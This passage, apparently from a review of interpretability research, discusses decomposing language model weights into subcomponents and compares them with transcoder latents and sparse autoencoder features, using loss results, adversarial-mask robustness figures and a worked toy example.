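In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They used both random masks and adversarial ones, which are optimised to damage the output as much as possible. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, about 10,000 were ever important, and about 205 were important on a typical token.

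The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Version | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

These are respectable results for replacing every layer at once, but the last two rows show that the subcomponents marked as unimportant do matter a little, and they matter a lot against an adversary. The researchers measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original, where 0 means no change. The figure was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging mask, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. They argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but the rule that unimportant parts can be removed in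 any combination holds only partly.

The subcomponents tend to matter on coherent kinds of input, and they were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents. The researchers used them to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. When they allowed more subcomponents, the number in use stayed roughly constant, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary. This is some of the best evidence that a decomposition can have a definite size. However, it comes from one small model, and Shi and colleagues note that no outside group has checked the work.

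Methods with other objectives have been applied to larger models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites weight matrices as units with few incoming and outgoing connections, in models up to Qwen3.5-27B, and one variant needs no data. Having few connections makes a circuit easier to trace, but requiring this is different from requiring that the units be removable in any combination. Another method, from *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), looks for components that reconstruct the gradients, rather than the weights, on each input.

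### Do weight components match activation features?

In the toy model of superposition, the weight components match the features almost perfectly. Each component writes along the direction of one feature, so splitting the weights also produces an overcomplete set of directions for the activations, as Braun and colleagues point out.

The evidence from the language model is less direct. Bushnaq and colleagues compared subcomponents with transcoder latents on accuracy, sparsity, interpretability and splitting. When each method used its usual training objective, fewer subcomponents than latents had to be active to reach the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when they matched the objectives. None of these comparisons tests whether a subcomponent and a latent pick out the same direction.

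There are also reasons to expect subcomponents to differ from dictionary latents. Subcomponents in attention layers often span several heads, and some work in pairs. One pair detects "it" followed by a verb like "is". This detection is a step in a computation, and a dictionary for one layer's activations would contain at most its result. Bushnaq and colleagues also distinguish two senses in which a subcomponent can be active. The input may lie along the direction it reads, or the output may depend on it. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because a later layer can suppress the subcomponent's effect. A latent's value resembles the first sense, so a dictionary may show many units as active that the network isn't using on that input.

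Some subcomponents seemed polysemantic. They took part in one computation when the input pointed along the direction they read and in an unrelated one when it pointed the opposite way. The researchers added a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important, to help separate such cases during training.

Decomposing the weights still requires assumptions. In the layer with the cubes and eggs, suppose that one later matrix reads colour, with the weights (1, 0), and another reads shape, with (0, 1). Each matrix then has a single part, and the decomposition finds colour and shape, whereas a sparse autoencoder's training would favour the four kinds of object. Now suppose instead that one matrix copies both coordinates unchanged. We could split it into a colour part and a shape part, and every object would need both. We could also split it into a part that reads and writes along (0.6, 0.8) and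 another that does so along (−0.8, 0.6). A red cube at (3, 4) and a blue egg at (−3, −4) lie exactly along the first of these directions, so they need only one part, and the average number of parts needed per object falls from 2 to 1.5. Both splits add up to the original matrix and still work under every permitted mask. A method that favours fewer active parts would therefore choose the second split, even if everything after that matrix reads colour and shape.
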